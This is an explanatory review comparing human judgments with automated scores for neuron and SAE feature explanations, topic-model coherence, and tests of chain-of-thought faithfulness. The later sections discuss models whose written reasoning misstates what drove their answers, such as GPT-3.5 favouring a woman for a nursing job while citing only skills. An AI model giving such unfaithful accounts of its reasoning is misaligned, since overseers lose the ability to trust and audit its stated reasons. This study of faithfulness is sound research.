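Majority voting helps, but it ignores how rare the concept is. The researchers used Bayes' rule instead. If y of m raters answer "yes", each rater errs with probability η, and the concept is present with prior probability π, then

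P(present) = π(1 − η)^y η^(m−y) / [π(1 − η)^y η^(m−y) + (1 − π)η^y(1 − η)^(m−y)]

They set π in two ways: at 5% for every image, or separately for each image from SigLIP's estimate. The table shows the formula worked out for three raters and η = 0.23, with 60% as an example SigLIP estimate.

| "Yes" answers out of 3 | Majority vote | Bayes, prior 5% | Bayes, prior 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.66 | 0.98 |
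| 2 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.31 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

Two "yes" answers out of three are still more likely to be a mistake than a real sighting if the prior is 5%, but they are fairly convincing if it is 60%.

Combining ratings this way cut the number needed per image to about a third. Together, the two techniques reduced the cost of reaching a given accuracy about 40-fold compared with random sampling and majority voting. The researchers tested them in a simulation with 23% label noise and in a crowd study of ten neurons, with 600 images per neuron and nine raters per image, using ImageNet's labels as the reference.

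### What the crowd study found

The main study evaluated five explanation methods on 100 neurons in each of two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and ViT-B-16. For each of the 1,000 neuron-explanation pairs, three raters judged each of 180 images. This cost $2.16 per pair, or $2,160 in total, while the older approach would have cost about $90,000.

Linear Explanations, a method fitted to the whole range of activations, ranked first on both classifiers. MAIA and DnD, two newer methods that use language models, did not beat simpler ones, partly because they focus on the strongest activations and produce explanations that are too specific. The best average correlation was only about 0.2.

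The raters did not agree much. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.27 for ResNet-50 and 0.19 for ViT-B-16. Three of the researchers labelled images from the ten-neuron test themselves and reached 0.77, compared with 0.40 for the crowd, so careful raters can evidently do this task. Some of the disagreement in the main study came from the explanations, because MAIA sometimes produced "Undetermined Selectivity", which is hard to label images for.

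SigLIP's role in the headline result deserves more attention because it helped choose the five methods and supplied the prior for combining the ratings, and the winning method uses it to generate explanations. Importance sampling corrects for SigLIP's influence, but the prior does not, because it mixes SigLIP's output into the labels treated as human. The ViT-B-16 results show how large this effect is.

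| Method | SigLIP alone | Human ratings with SigLIP prior | Human ratings with 5% prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.297 | 0.245 | 0.102 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.185 | 0.157 | 0.093 |
| MAIA | 0.150 | 0.126 | 0.056 |
| INVERT | 0.134 | 0.117 | 0.064 |
| DnD | 0.105 | 0.090 | 0.069 |

With the SigLIP prior, the human study ranks the five methods exactly as SigLIP does alone. With the 5% prior, the rank correlation between the two falls to 0.6, and Linear Explanations' lead over CLIP-Dissect shrinks from 0.088 to 0.008, which is well within the noise. The bottom three methods are also too close to separate with the 5% prior. Linear Explanations still comes first on both classifiers and under a majority vote, so the ranking at the top is probably right, but the size of its lead depends heavily on SigLIP. The researchers got similar results with SigLIP 2 as the prior, but this is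 a weak independent check because SigLIP 2 is a newer version of the same model.

SigLIP may still be more accurate than human ratings at the main study's budget of 540 labels per neuron. In the ten-neuron test, human ratings with the 5% prior needed about 800 labels per neuron to match SigLIP alone. Combining human ratings with SigLIP worked better than using either alone, and SigLIP alone had about 15% more error than the combination. However, the test used fairly unambiguous ImageNet classes, which are about the easiest concepts for a vision model.

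### Rating faithfulness without seeing the model

Some studies ask crowd workers to do much more than label snow. In *XAI-Arena*, Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model can rate explanations of predictions from tabular data, such as whether a customer will cancel a phone contract. The ratings run from 1 to 7 on eight dimensions, including clarity, actionability and faithfulness. The model, GPT-5.4, gave its ratings in four roles in turn: developer, data scientist, manager and end user.

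Forty-eight people recruited online rated explanations from a single customer-churn case. Four of these were text-only. Two came from SHAP, which gives each customer attribute a share of the credit for the prediction, and two from DiCE, which lists small changes that would reverse it. The researchers averaged the human ratings over people and the model's ratings over roles, which left 32 pairs of averages (four explanations on eight dimensions). The rank correlation between the human and model averages was 0.693.

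The overall correlation of 0.693 mixes two kinds of agreement. Human and model ratings may both be higher for clarity than for actionability, which would raise the correlation even if they disagreed about which explanation was best. Someone choosing between SHAP and DiCE needs agreement about which explanation is better, and that varies widely by dimension. The correlation within single dimensions runs from 1.000 for simplicity and transparency down to −0.894 for actionability, where people and the model ranked the explanations in nearly opposite orders. Each of these correlations is based on four explanations, so they mean little individually. For faithfulness the correlation was 0.8, and a random ordering of four items would do at least that well one time in six. Fleischhauer and colleagues call the separate results exploratory, and the overall correlation needs the same caution.

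The faithfulness question was "How closely does the explanation reflect the real reasoning of the ML model?" Neither the participants nor GPT-5.4 could look inside the model, so their answers were impressions. The participants presumably judged by how complete and sensible the explanation looked. GPT-5.4 could also have relied on the names of the explanation method and the type of model, which were both in its prompt. Across the full set of model ratings, the choice of explanation method accounted for roughly 87% of the variation in faithfulness. GPT-5.4 may have been rating SHAP's reputation more than any particular SHAP explanation. Giving it the same explanations with the method names removed or swapped would test this.

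The comparison with technical measures also suggests that the ratings capture something other than faithfulness. GPT-5.4's faithfulness ratings had a correlation of −0.127 with a measure that removes attributes in the explanation's order of importance and records how much the prediction changes. The ratings correlated much better, at up to 0.749, with measures of stability, which check whether an explanation stays the same when the input changes slightly. However, a stable explanation can still be wrong, and much of this correlation could come just from SHAP being both more stable and more highly rated than LIME, the other method in this comparison.

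### Using the activations as the reference

Researchers can evaluate explanations of what activates a feature without human ratings by using the feature's own activations as the reference, as Zhang and Wang (2026) do in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*. They argue that SAE features should be "atomic interpretable units", meaning roughly that each feature stands for one concept and each concept has one feature. To test whether a feature stands for one concept, they give a language model an explanation of the feature and three new passages, one each with high, medium and low activation, and ask it to rank the passages by activation. Only the exact order counts as correct, so guessing succeeds one time in six.

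The main finding is that explanations of dominant features, those with the largest average share of total activation across all tokens, led to the right order slightly less often than explanations of other features. Across more than 600 SAEs, the rate was 61.8% for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1% for the rest. The gap appeared in only 65.2% of the SAEs, and for two of the seven SAE designs the difference went slightly the other way but was not statistically significant. The gap still matters because errors about dominant features distort more of an analysis than errors about minor ones. Dominant features were also more often near-duplicates, with 1.64 times as many close matches as the average active feature.

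A low score could reflect a poor explanation rather than a feature that mixes concepts. The explainer was Mistral 7B, a fairly old, small model, and its explanations were limited to 15 words. Zhang and Wang allowed longer explanations, compared features that activate equally often, and used the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol as explainer and judge for six SAEs. The gap remained on average. It also appeared in synthetic SAEs with known concepts, where the scoring used no language model.

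Another of their tests shows a weakness in yes-or-no scoring. They took 80 synthetic features and compared each correct explanation with a version that reversed the strong and medium activations. The correct explanation scored higher on the ranking task for all 80 features, on a method that predicts activation levels for 67, and on methods like detection and fuzzing for at most 22. Those last methods test only whether the feature activates at all, and both explanations make the same prediction about that. Crowd workers who only mark a concept as present or absent would have the same problem.

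The activation record shows whether an explanation lets a language model predict the feature, but not whether a person could use the explanation or would understand it the way the model does. Testing that still requires human readers, and Zhang and Wang's ranking task would be easy enough to give them.

### How the designs compare

| Study | Who rated | What people did | What the automated method did | How the study measured agreement |
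|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Network Dissection* | Crowd workers | Accepted or rejected a label for top patches | Matched activations to labelled pixels | Share of labels accepted |
| MILANNOTATIONS | Paid annotators | Described top image regions | Described the same kind of regions | Similarity of each description to human text |
| OpenAI | Contractors | Ranked five explanations of one neuron | Simulated activations | Preference within a neuron |
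| *Beyond Top Activations* | Crowd workers | Marked images containing a concept | Estimated the same thing | Error per neuron in the test, then averages per method |
| *XAI-Arena* | 48 online participants | Answered eight rating questions | Answered the same questions in four roles | Correlation of averages |
| *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* | Nobody | Nothing | Ranked passages by activation | Accuracy per feature, then averages |

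The cause of a disagreement is easier to find when people and the automated method do the same task. If SigLIP and a crowd worker differ over whether an image shows a train, someone can check the image. It is harder to explain why a simulation score differs from a contractor's ranking, because the cause could be the simulator, the choice of excerpts or the contractor's taste in explanations.

Agreement on averages is enough to choose a method, but not to trust an individual explanation. *Beyond Top Activations* reports an expected error in one pair's correlation of about 20% with the SigLIP prior and 25% without it. Averaging over 100 neurons removes much of that error. A safety researcher investigating one suspicious feature can't average across neurons, and would do better to spend money on more labels for that feature, preferably from careful raters.

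## Coherence scores compared with human judgments

Researchers compared coherence scores for topic models with human judgments long before anyone applied sparse autoencoders to language models. Each topic gives every word a probability, and users normally see only the five or ten most probable. *Machine Reading Tea Leaves* (Lau, Newman and Baldwin, 2014) quotes two topics from a collection of news articles. "Farmers, farm, food, rice, agriculture" is obviously about farming, but it is hard to say what "stories, undated, receive, scheduled, clients" is about.

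### Word intrusion

Researchers used to judge topic models mainly by held-out likelihood, the probability a model gives to documents left out of its training. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) tested whether models with a high likelihood also had topics that made sense to people. They took a topic's five most probable words and added an intruder, a word that was improbable in that topic. The intruder was also probable in another topic, so people couldn't spot it just because it was rare. Eight crowd workers saw the six words in random order and picked the one they thought didn't belong. The topic's score was the share of workers who picked the intruder.

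Most people pick "apple" as the word that doesn't belong in "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow". With "car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire", they can only guess, with a one-in-six chance of being right.

The study covered three kinds of topic model, each with 50, 100 and 150 topics, on articles from the New York Times and Wikipedia. The correlated topic model, which usually had the best likelihood, got the worst human scores. Across the models, those with higher likelihood tended to get lower human scores.

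The choice of intruder also affects the score. Chang and colleagues suspected that the correlated topic model did badly partly because its topics are related, so an intruder from one topic can fit quite well in another.

### Scoring coherence from word counts

Running a crowd study for every new model is slow, so researchers looked for a score they could compute. The usual choice is normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which measures how much more often two words appear near each other than chance would predict:

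NPMI(a, b) = log[P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))] / −log P(a, b)

P(a) is the share of short stretches of text, often ten words long, that contain word a, and P(a, b) is the share that contain both a and b. The counts come from a large reference corpus such as Wikipedia. NPMI is 1 for words that only appear together, 0 for words that appear together as often as chance predicts, and close to −1 for words that almost never do. A topic's coherence is the sum or average of the scores for all pairs of its top words. This table uses invented counts for a million stretches of text.

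| Pair | Contain first word | Contain second word | Contain both | Compared with chance | NPMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| snow, ice | 1,000 | 2,000 | 200 | 100 times as often | 0.54 |
| snow, Tuesday | 1,000 | 5,000 | 5 | as often | 0.00 |
| basidia, hyphae | 10 | 10 | 8 | 80,000 times as often | 0.96 |

Few people know that "basidia" and "hyphae" are both parts of fungi, but the pair has a much higher coherence score than "snow" and "ice."

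In early checks, coherence scores agreed well with human judgments. For *Automatic Evaluation of Topic Coherence*, Newman, Lau and colleagues (2010) had nine people rate 237 topics from news articles and books on a three-point scale. Their coherence score used only the numerator of the formula, without the normalization. The score's rank correlation with the ratings reached 0.78 for news and 0.77 for books, while individual raters' correlation with the rest of the group averaged 0.79 for news and 0.82 for books.

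Lau and colleagues added the normalization because the simpler score favours rare words. People gave the highest rating to both a music topic, "album, band, music, release, song", and a biology topic, "cell, hormone, insulin, muscle, receptor". Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the simpler score was 0.37 for the music topic and 0.61 for the biology topic. With NPMI, the scores were 0.56 and 0.59.

One comparison of NPMI and word intrusion with human ratings used the topics from *Reading Tea Leaves*. The correlations depended heavily on whether the scores were first averaged for each topic model.

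| Compared with human ratings | Wikipedia, model averages | Wikipedia, single topics | News, model averages | News, single topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPMI | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| Word intrusion by people | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.64 |

As with neuron explanations, agreement on average scores helps a researcher choose between whole models but is little evidence that a single topic's score is accurate. Each of the high correlations was also calculated from only nine models. NPMI still did about as well on single topics as a single human rater, whose correlation with the other raters was about 0.63.

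The second row shows that two human tests of the same quality agreed only moderately on single topics, which is a problem for anyone who wants a human gold standard. In a topic about companies, people tended to pick "loch" as the intruder, although it was one of the topic's own words. The topic's intrusion score was only 0.25, but the odd word had little effect on people who rated the topic as a whole, and they gave it 0.94 out of 1. The opposite happened with "choice, count, give, i.e., simply, unionist". Everyone found the intruder, but the remaining words have no theme, and the rating was 0.14.

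### Differences that people don't see

By 2021, topic models built on neural networks were scoring higher than older ones on NPMI. Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, reviewed 40 papers that claimed such models produced more coherent topics, and found that none included a human evaluation of coherence. They then ran their own evaluation, with at least 15 crowd workers per topic, to compare latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), the standard older method, with two neural models.

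NPMI ranked D-VAE, one of the neural models, clearly first and LDA second. Human judgments agreed only partly with that ranking on word intrusion, where D-VAE did better than LDA, and disagreed with it on ratings, where LDA did better. For individual topics, NPMI's correlation with the human scores was between 0.17 and 0.48, much lower than in 2010. A narrower range of topic quality probably explains some of the drop. Newman and colleagues deliberately chose collections that would produce both good and bad topics, whereas Hoyle and colleagues tuned each model for high NPMI before showing its topics to people.

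To find out how often NPMI would mislead someone comparing models, the researchers repeatedly drew two random sets of 50 topics and treated each set as one model's output. When NPMI showed a significant difference between the sets, the human scores showed no meaningful difference in 31% to 48% of cases, depending on the task and the reference corpus. A related measure, C_v, did somewhat better, at 19% to 45%. When NPMI showed no significant difference, the human scores differed in 47% to 78% of cases, though the human comparison could detect smaller gaps because it used every worker's answer rather than one number per topic.

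Obscure vocabulary explains part of the mismatch. Workers knew most of the words over 90% of the time for LDA and the other neural model, but only 70% of the time for D-VAE. One D-VAE topic, "inc, 6mo, earns, otc, rev" and five more financial shorthand terms, had an NPMI of 0.56 and an average rating of 1.6 out of 3. An LDA topic about New York's city government had an NPMI of 0.09, but every worker found its intruder word. Leaving out the workers who didn't know the words improved D-VAE's human scores, but NPMI still exaggerated the differences between models.

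Crowd workers weren't always the better judges. Only 23% of them found the intruder in a topic that included "bedroom, bath, taxes, broker, weeks". Those words come from property listings, which are common in the New York Times, and someone who knew the archive might have recognised them.

In *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*, Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues (2026) recruited ten philosophy students to judge topics from 16,917 philosophy of science articles. Even with raters who knew the field, word intrusion and automated coherence did not always agree. Neither measure can detect when a model produces several coherent topics that are all about the same thing. To test for this, the researchers showed the students eight words and asked whether they came from one topic or two. The students' answers appeared to track topic diversity, the share of top words that are not repeats.

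### Language models as judges of topics

*ProxAnn* (Hoyle, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2025) has annotators judge documents instead of words, which is closer to what people do with SAE features. An annotator reads seven documents and 15 keywords from a topic, writes a label for it, and then rates how well seven other documents fit that label. A language model gets nearly the same instructions. A topic is considered better when the ratings more closely follow the topic model's assignments.

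The best language models were statistically indistinguishable from a human annotator, though that is easier to achieve where people disagree. The annotators' chance-corrected agreement on fit was 0.55 to 0.71 for Wikipedia topics, but only 0.31 to 0.37 for topics from summaries of congressional bills. LDA also did at least as well as the newer models in the human annotations, which supports the doubts raised in 2021 about the neural models' lead.

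*Model Directions, Not Words* (2025) has since combined topic models with SAEs by building topics from SAE features. It has a language model choose which of two topic models better describes a document, then compares the resulting rankings with human rankings on two datasets.

### The intruder test for SAE features

The intruder test that Paulo and Belrose adapted to SAE features uses four passages that activate a feature with similar strength and one intruder that activates some other feature. Each passage is 32 tokens long. Highlighting marks the activating tokens in the four passages and random tokens in the intruder.

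People were right 64% of the time on 105 features from SmolLM2, a very small language model with 135 million parameters. If they guessed at random among the five options whenever they didn't see the answer, they saw it about 55% of the time. Accuracy was 78% when the passages came from the strongest tenth of a feature's activations. A third of the features scored over 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%, not far above the 20% expected by chance.

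The table shows how closely several automated scores followed human accuracy across features.

| Automated score | Correlation with human accuracy |
|---|---|
| Intruder test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge | 0.83 |
| Embedding score, after extra training | 0.78 |
| Fuzzing | 0.77 |
| Intruder test, in the comparison of methods | 0.75 |
| Detection | 0.48 |
| Embedding score, without extra training | 0.42 |

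In an earlier version of the paper, which used 56 features, Paulo and Belrose reported similar results for the intruder test, with 65% human accuracy and a correlation of 0.84 with Claude.

These correlations are high for individual features, especially since each human score comes from only 10 to 20 prompts. With 15 prompts, chance typically moves a feature's score by about 12 percentage points, and this noise lowers the correlation. However, fuzzing, which requires a written explanation, did about as well as the intruder test in the comparison of methods. Skipping the explanation therefore has no obvious advantage in accuracy when predicting which features people find coherent.

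The raters were the researchers. They knew how SAE features tend to behave and saw the same feature several times, while the language model had no access to earlier prompts. They shuffled the features to limit learning, but practice may still partly explain why people usually scored higher than the model. Paulo and Belrose interpret the gap more favourably, as a sign that the model isn't finding patterns too convoluted for people.

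They also compared two raters on 40 features. The raters' scores correlated at 0.87 with each other, and Claude's correlated at 0.86 with one rater and 0.69 with the other. Each feature had only three to five prompts, so a single answer could move its score by 20 to 33 points. Raters from outside the project would make the test better, as would features from a larger language model. The paper applies the automated scores to features from larger models, including Gemma 2 9B, but compares those scores only with one another.

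The difficulty of the intruder matters here as much as it did for topics. Suppose a feature activates on snow, and the four passages all describe snowy villages. If the intruder is about a committee meeting, a judge can find it by noticing the snow, the village or the outdoor setting. A passage about a village in summer would be much harder to pick out, and would show whether snow is the common element. The highlighting could also reveal the intruder, because a judge might notice that four passages have important words highlighted while the fifth has "of" and "the", without seeing any connection between the important words.

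The embedding score, the faster variant without a judge, compares passages as vectors. For a new activating passage q, it computes

Δ = average similarity of q to activating passages − average similarity of q to non-activating passages

and does the reverse for a new non-activating passage. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The score is high when passages are closer to their own kind.

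This worked badly at first, probably because the embedding model didn't understand the highlighting. A feature for units of measurement might activate on "2000 kg of steel" and "10 tons of wheat", which have little in common if "kg" and "tons" don't stand out. Paulo and Belrose then trained the embedding model on about 300 features from another language model, and the correlation with human judgments rose from 0.42 to 0.78. They chose training features that scored above 0.7 on both fuzzing and detection. The coherence score may therefore work less well for features that are hard to put into words, which are the ones where a score without explanations would be most useful.

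### Coherence in image models

Vision researchers have a similar test, which inspired the embedding score. People see two images and choose the one that strongly activates part of the network, so guessing is right half the time. Issa, Liu and Klindt (2026), in *AutoPsych*, replace the people with models trained to imitate human judgments of how alike two images are. The models pick the odd one out in a set of images, and a neuron scores well if the images that activate it most strongly look alike. A second version tests whether different neurons respond to different things, much as the philosophy students did for topics. The conference abstract includes no figures for agreement with people on either test. These models could still differ from people on a neuron whose images share a meaning but look nothing alike.

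Bocini (2025), in *Beyond Anecdotal Evidence*, proposed InterpScore, which averages four measurements of a neuron:

- how well its activation separates images of a concept from other images;
- how much changing it alters the network's output;
- how stable it is when the images are distorted;
- how often people name the concept when they see the images.

He tested it on ten neurons in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Without the human part, the average had a rank correlation of 0.33 with human recognition, and ten unrelated pairs of numbers would show a correlation at least that strong about a third of the time. The component scores listed in the thesis give a lower correlation, about 0.09. Bocini counts the result as an improvement on separation alone, but all ten neurons scored almost exactly 1 on separation, so those scores had almost no chance of correlating with anything.

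### Coherent features that barely affect the output

Suppose two features activate on the same passages about snow, but setting only one of them to zero changes the model's next-word predictions. Their coherence scores will still be identical. The intruder test uses the model only to record activations, so it can't show what the model does with them. Features that look coherent appear even in networks with shuffled weights.

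Bocini measured human recognition and effect on the output separately for his ten neurons. He set each neuron's activation to zero, then to double its original value, and recorded how far the network's final vector for the image moved. People named the concept in 78% of the mushroom neuron's images, but changing that neuron moved the vector by only about 9% of its length, the smallest effect of the ten. The fashion-model neuron had the largest effect, about 37%, but people named its concept in only 44% of the images. Across all ten neurons, the rank correlation between recognition and effect was about −0.14, which is indistinguishable from zero in such a small sample. The mushroom neuron may still matter, because even a small movement could be important if it is in the direction that identifies mushrooms.

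Predictions of a feature's activations may also be accurate enough for a test but too inaccurate for the model to run on. Paulo and Belrose describe their earlier attempt to run a language model on predicted activations instead of the real ones, which had mostly negative results.

A feature can also matter to the output without looking coherent. The feature that made a model write about reputation would probably do badly on an intruder test, because no simple description fit the text that activated it. An investigator who kept only coherent features would discard it.

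## Causal faithfulness tests compared with human labels

Causal faithfulness tests change something and check whether the output responds as the explanation implies. Researchers have compared these tests with two kinds of human label: words that people highlight as evidence for an answer, and people's judgments of whether written reasoning reflects how a model reached its answer.

### Highlighted words

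Suppose a classifier gives a film review a 0.90 probability of being positive, and an explanation method highlights "the acting is superb" as the reason. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of this kind, proposed two tests of whether the classifier relied on those words:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Here x is the input, r is the highlighted text, and m is the probability of the class the model originally predicted. Suppose that probability is 0.90 for the full input. If deleting the highlighted text lowers it to 0.35, comprehensiveness is 0.55. If the highlighted text alone gives 0.88, sufficiency is 0.02. A good highlight has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. But deletion can leave odd text, so a drop in probability may partly reflect the damage to the sentence.

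ERASER also includes seven datasets, on subjects from film reviews to clinical trials, in which annotators highlighted the text that supports the correct answer. In one dataset, according to *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (2022), crowd workers highlighted the words in a question that justify the right choice. Agreement between annotators was good, with a kappa of 0.62 to 0.85 on the six datasets where the ERASER team measured it.

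These highlights can validate a measure of plausibility. In some datasets, though, annotators marked only enough evidence to justify the answer, so a method that highlights a different, equally good sentence loses credit. To address this, DeYoung and colleagues collected exhaustive highlights for part of the data.

The human highlights can't validate comprehensiveness or sufficiency. DeYoung and colleagues state clearly that agreement with people does not establish what a model relied on. If the classifier had learned that reviews naming a certain director are usually positive, the faithful highlight would be the director's name. That highlight would score well on comprehensiveness and have no overlap with the human highlights, and both results would be correct.

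### Tests for written reasoning

A chain of thought is the reasoning a language model writes before its answer. If asked what 12 pens cost at three for £2, a model might write: "12 pens make 4 groups of 3. Each group costs £2. 4 × 2 = 8. The answer is £8." Researchers have several ways to test whether such text affected the answer.

| Test | Example | Result that counts in the reasoning's favour |
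|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Stop after "4 groups of 3" and ask for the answer | The answer isn't £8 yet |
| Adding mistakes | Change "4 groups" to "5 groups" | The answer changes, perhaps to £10 |
| Removing steps | Delete "Each group costs £2" | The answer changes |
| Paraphrasing | Write "a dozen pens is four sets of three" | The answer stays at £8 |
| Filler tokens | Replace all the reasoning with a row of dots | The answer changes |
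| Counterfactual edits to the input | Raise the price to £3 per group | The answer changes as the reasoning implies |
| Simulatability | Show someone the reasoning and ask what the model will say for 15 pens | The person predicts correctly |
| CC-SHAP | Measure how much each word of the question contributes to the answer and to the reasoning | The same words matter for both |

The same result can mean opposite things in two tests with the same name. Paraphrasing tests originally checked whether the exact wording of the reasoning carried hidden information, so an unchanged answer suggested that the reasoning was faithful. The version in *FaithCoT-Bench* may distort or invert the meaning of a step, so an unchanged answer suggests that the reasoning is unfaithful.

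Most of these tests measure whether the answer depends on the text, not whether the text describes the computation. A capable model may compute that the pens cost £8 before it writes anything. In one example from *MicroLens* (2026), which translates a model's intermediate activations into words, "Canberra" already ranked first at the question mark, long before the model mentioned Australia in its reasoning. The early answering test would count against that reasoning, though the written steps could still describe how the model found the answer.

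The tests can also miss real dependence. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) proposes that a model reading a finished chain mostly follows whatever answer the chain states. If so, a mistake in the first sentence of the pen example might not change the model's answer as long as "The answer is £8" remained at the end, even if the model had needed that sentence to work out the price in the first place. A step also looks unimportant if an earlier one contains the same information, so *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) tests each step twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with their numbers altered.

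Editing the input avoids some of these difficulties, but what a test can detect depends on the edit. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be self-consistent, describes edits to the factors described as decisive in the model's reasoning. These edits can show that a stated reason had no influence, but they can't reveal an unstated reason that did. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) vary every concept in the question, whether or not the explanation mentions it. In their opening example, GPT-3.5 chose between a man and a woman for a nursing job and preferred the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped only the candidates' genders, it still preferred the woman, in 70% of trials. Its explanations cited skills, traits and age, but never gender.

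For each concept, the test measures how far the distribution of answers shifts when the concept changes, and how often the explanations imply that the concept mattered. Faithfulness is the correlation between these two measures across concepts. In the nursing case, gender has a large effect but the explanations never mention it, which lowers the correlation. A language model makes the edits that change each concept and decides what each explanation cites. People could usefully check both, since anyone can see whether an edit changed only the gender and whether an explanation mentions it.

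### Expert labels for whole traces

*FaithCoT-Bench* compares automated tests with expert verdicts on individual traces, each a piece of written reasoning with its answer. The more than 1,000 usable traces came from Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which were given 378 questions on logic, common misconceptions, algebra and biomedicine.

Two specialists in language-model reasoning labelled the traces. They were instructed to ignore whether the answer was correct and judge whether the trace truthfully represents the model's reasoning, errors included. Since they couldn't observe that reasoning, they looked for signs of unfaithfulness in the text. Some suggested that the model had picked its answer first and justified it afterwards, such as discussing only the evidence for the chosen option. Others were gaps, contradictions and irrelevant steps. Skipped steps were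 the most common sign, at about a quarter of cases.

The kappa between the annotators was 0.81 to 0.97, depending on the dataset, but it was measured after they had discussed disagreements and uncertain cases, refined their categories, checked each other's labels and discarded whatever they couldn't resolve. They had first labelled the traces separately, and their agreement at that stage would be a much better measure of how consistently people can make this judgement.

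One published example shows that labels can be debatable. A model was asked what "coma" originally stood for. It wrote that the word comes from Greek and means deep sleep, and correctly concluded that it didn't stand for anything. The annotators marked the trace unfaithful for overturning its earlier reasoning without explanation. But a word borrowed from Greek isn't an abbreviation, so the conclusion follows well enough. Even if it didn't, the model may still have used that reasoning to reach its answer.

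The table shows each method's F1 score for finding unfaithful traces, averaged over the four datasets and two models in each column. F1 combines precision and recall. Answer tracing follows the probability of the final answer as the reasoning proceeds, and information gain measures how much the question reduces uncertainty about the reasoning. Both need token probabilities, which were available only for the open models.

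| Method | Llama and Qwen | GPT-4o mini and Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Perplexity (how predictable the text is) | 0.37 | – |
| Adding mistakes | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Shuffling the answer options | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Removing steps | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Early answering | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Answer tracing | 0.47 | – |
| Information gain | 0.38 | – |
| Model judge, step by step | 0.64 | 0.45 |
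| Model judge, whole trace | 0.72 | 0.52 |

The causal tests agreed poorly with the annotators. Chance-corrected agreement averaged 0.20 for adding mistakes, 0.14 for paraphrasing, 0.09 for removing steps, 0.06 for early answering and 0.04 for shuffling the options. Adding mistakes worked best on algebra, where each step usually depends on the one before.

The *FaithCoT-Bench* paper takes the lower scores for GPT-4o mini and Gemini as a sign that stronger models write more deceptively plausible reasoning. That may be true, but F1 also tends to fall when fewer traces are unfaithful, as does the score for random guessing. On the logic questions, the whole-trace judge had a lower F1 for GPT-4o mini than for Llama (0.71 against 0.78) but higher chance-corrected agreement with the annotators (0.59 against 0.46).

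The model judges' top scores are also unsurprising, because the judges read the same text as the annotators and the paper's evaluation prompt describes the same signs of unfaithfulness as the annotators' instructions. The scores show that a language model can apply this rubric much as two experts do. If the rubric leads annotators to mistake clumsy writing for unfaithfulness, the judge will make the same mistake and score well for it, while a causal test that gets the case right will lose points.

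### Whether a reader can tell

A reader can sometimes tell that an explanation is incomplete. If the steps in the pen trace led to £8 but the final answer was £10, the steps couldn't be the full explanation. Problems are much harder to spot when the text is coherent. Each nursing explanation looks reasonable on its own, and only the swapped question reveals the influence of gender.

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested how well people can identify which sentences in a model's reasoning influenced later ones. They deleted one sentence at a time from reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 32B, then had the model regenerate a later sentence to see whether its meaning changed. Eighty people with degrees then answered 50 questions. Each question offered four earlier sentences, only one of which would change the later sentence if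 deleted. Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. Their accuracy was 38% for DeepSeek-R1 and 21% for Qwen3. The most popular choice was right on 40% of the questions.

However, this was a strange task. In one item, the later sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," rather than the more obvious sentence that gives the length of a sprint. When the "Hmm" sentence was removed, the model began its next sentence differently, though it could still read the length in the question. The test therefore depends partly on the order in which a model writes things down. People could fail it and still notice that a trace gives a false reason for the answer.

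Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured influence on the final answer, which is closer to what an auditor needs to know. From each point in a trace, they had the model finish the problem 50 times and recorded how often it reached its original answer. The importance of a step is the change it makes:

importance = P(same answer after the step) − P(same answer before the step)

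In one geometry problem, the model wrote two similar remarks about a possible mistake. The first didn't change the probability, while the second led it to a sign error and raised the probability from about 52% to 94%.

Du and colleagues then had language models pick out the important steps from the text. The best judge without special training scored a ninth of the noise ceiling, which is the highest score possible given the remaining randomness in the measurements. Training helped, mostly on traces with wrong answers, where the trained models scored 0.28 to 0.30. Guessing would score about 0.02, and the ceiling was about 0.6. On traces with right answers, the trained models scored only 0.065 to 0.10, against a ceiling of 0.51 to 0.64. The judges were fairly small models, so stronger ones might do better, but making the trained models larger had little effect. The study didn't test people,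 who might also do better.

A step with no measured importance can still be a true description. Du and colleagues point out that even when a step is logically necessary, deleting it can leave the probability unchanged because the model would work it out again. This problem applies to every test that deletes steps.

### Right and wrong answers

Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, re-analysed the public release of FaithCoT-Bench and separated traces with right answers from traces with wrong ones. Of the 1,303 fully labelled traces, 340 were unfaithful, and 233 of those (69%) had wrong answers. Calling every wrong answer unfaithful gave an AUROC of 0.70, at least as high as any of the calculated metrics they tried. This rule needs the answer key, so it isn't a usable detector, but it shows that a metric could score well on this benchmark just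 by tracking errors.

The next table shows the two groups separately. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and a score below 0.5 means a metric tends to rank items in the wrong order.

| Signal | Wrong answers | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Removing steps, read as intended | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Instability of the answer as steps accumulate, reversed | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| Whether earlier text supports each step | 0.54 | 0.63 |
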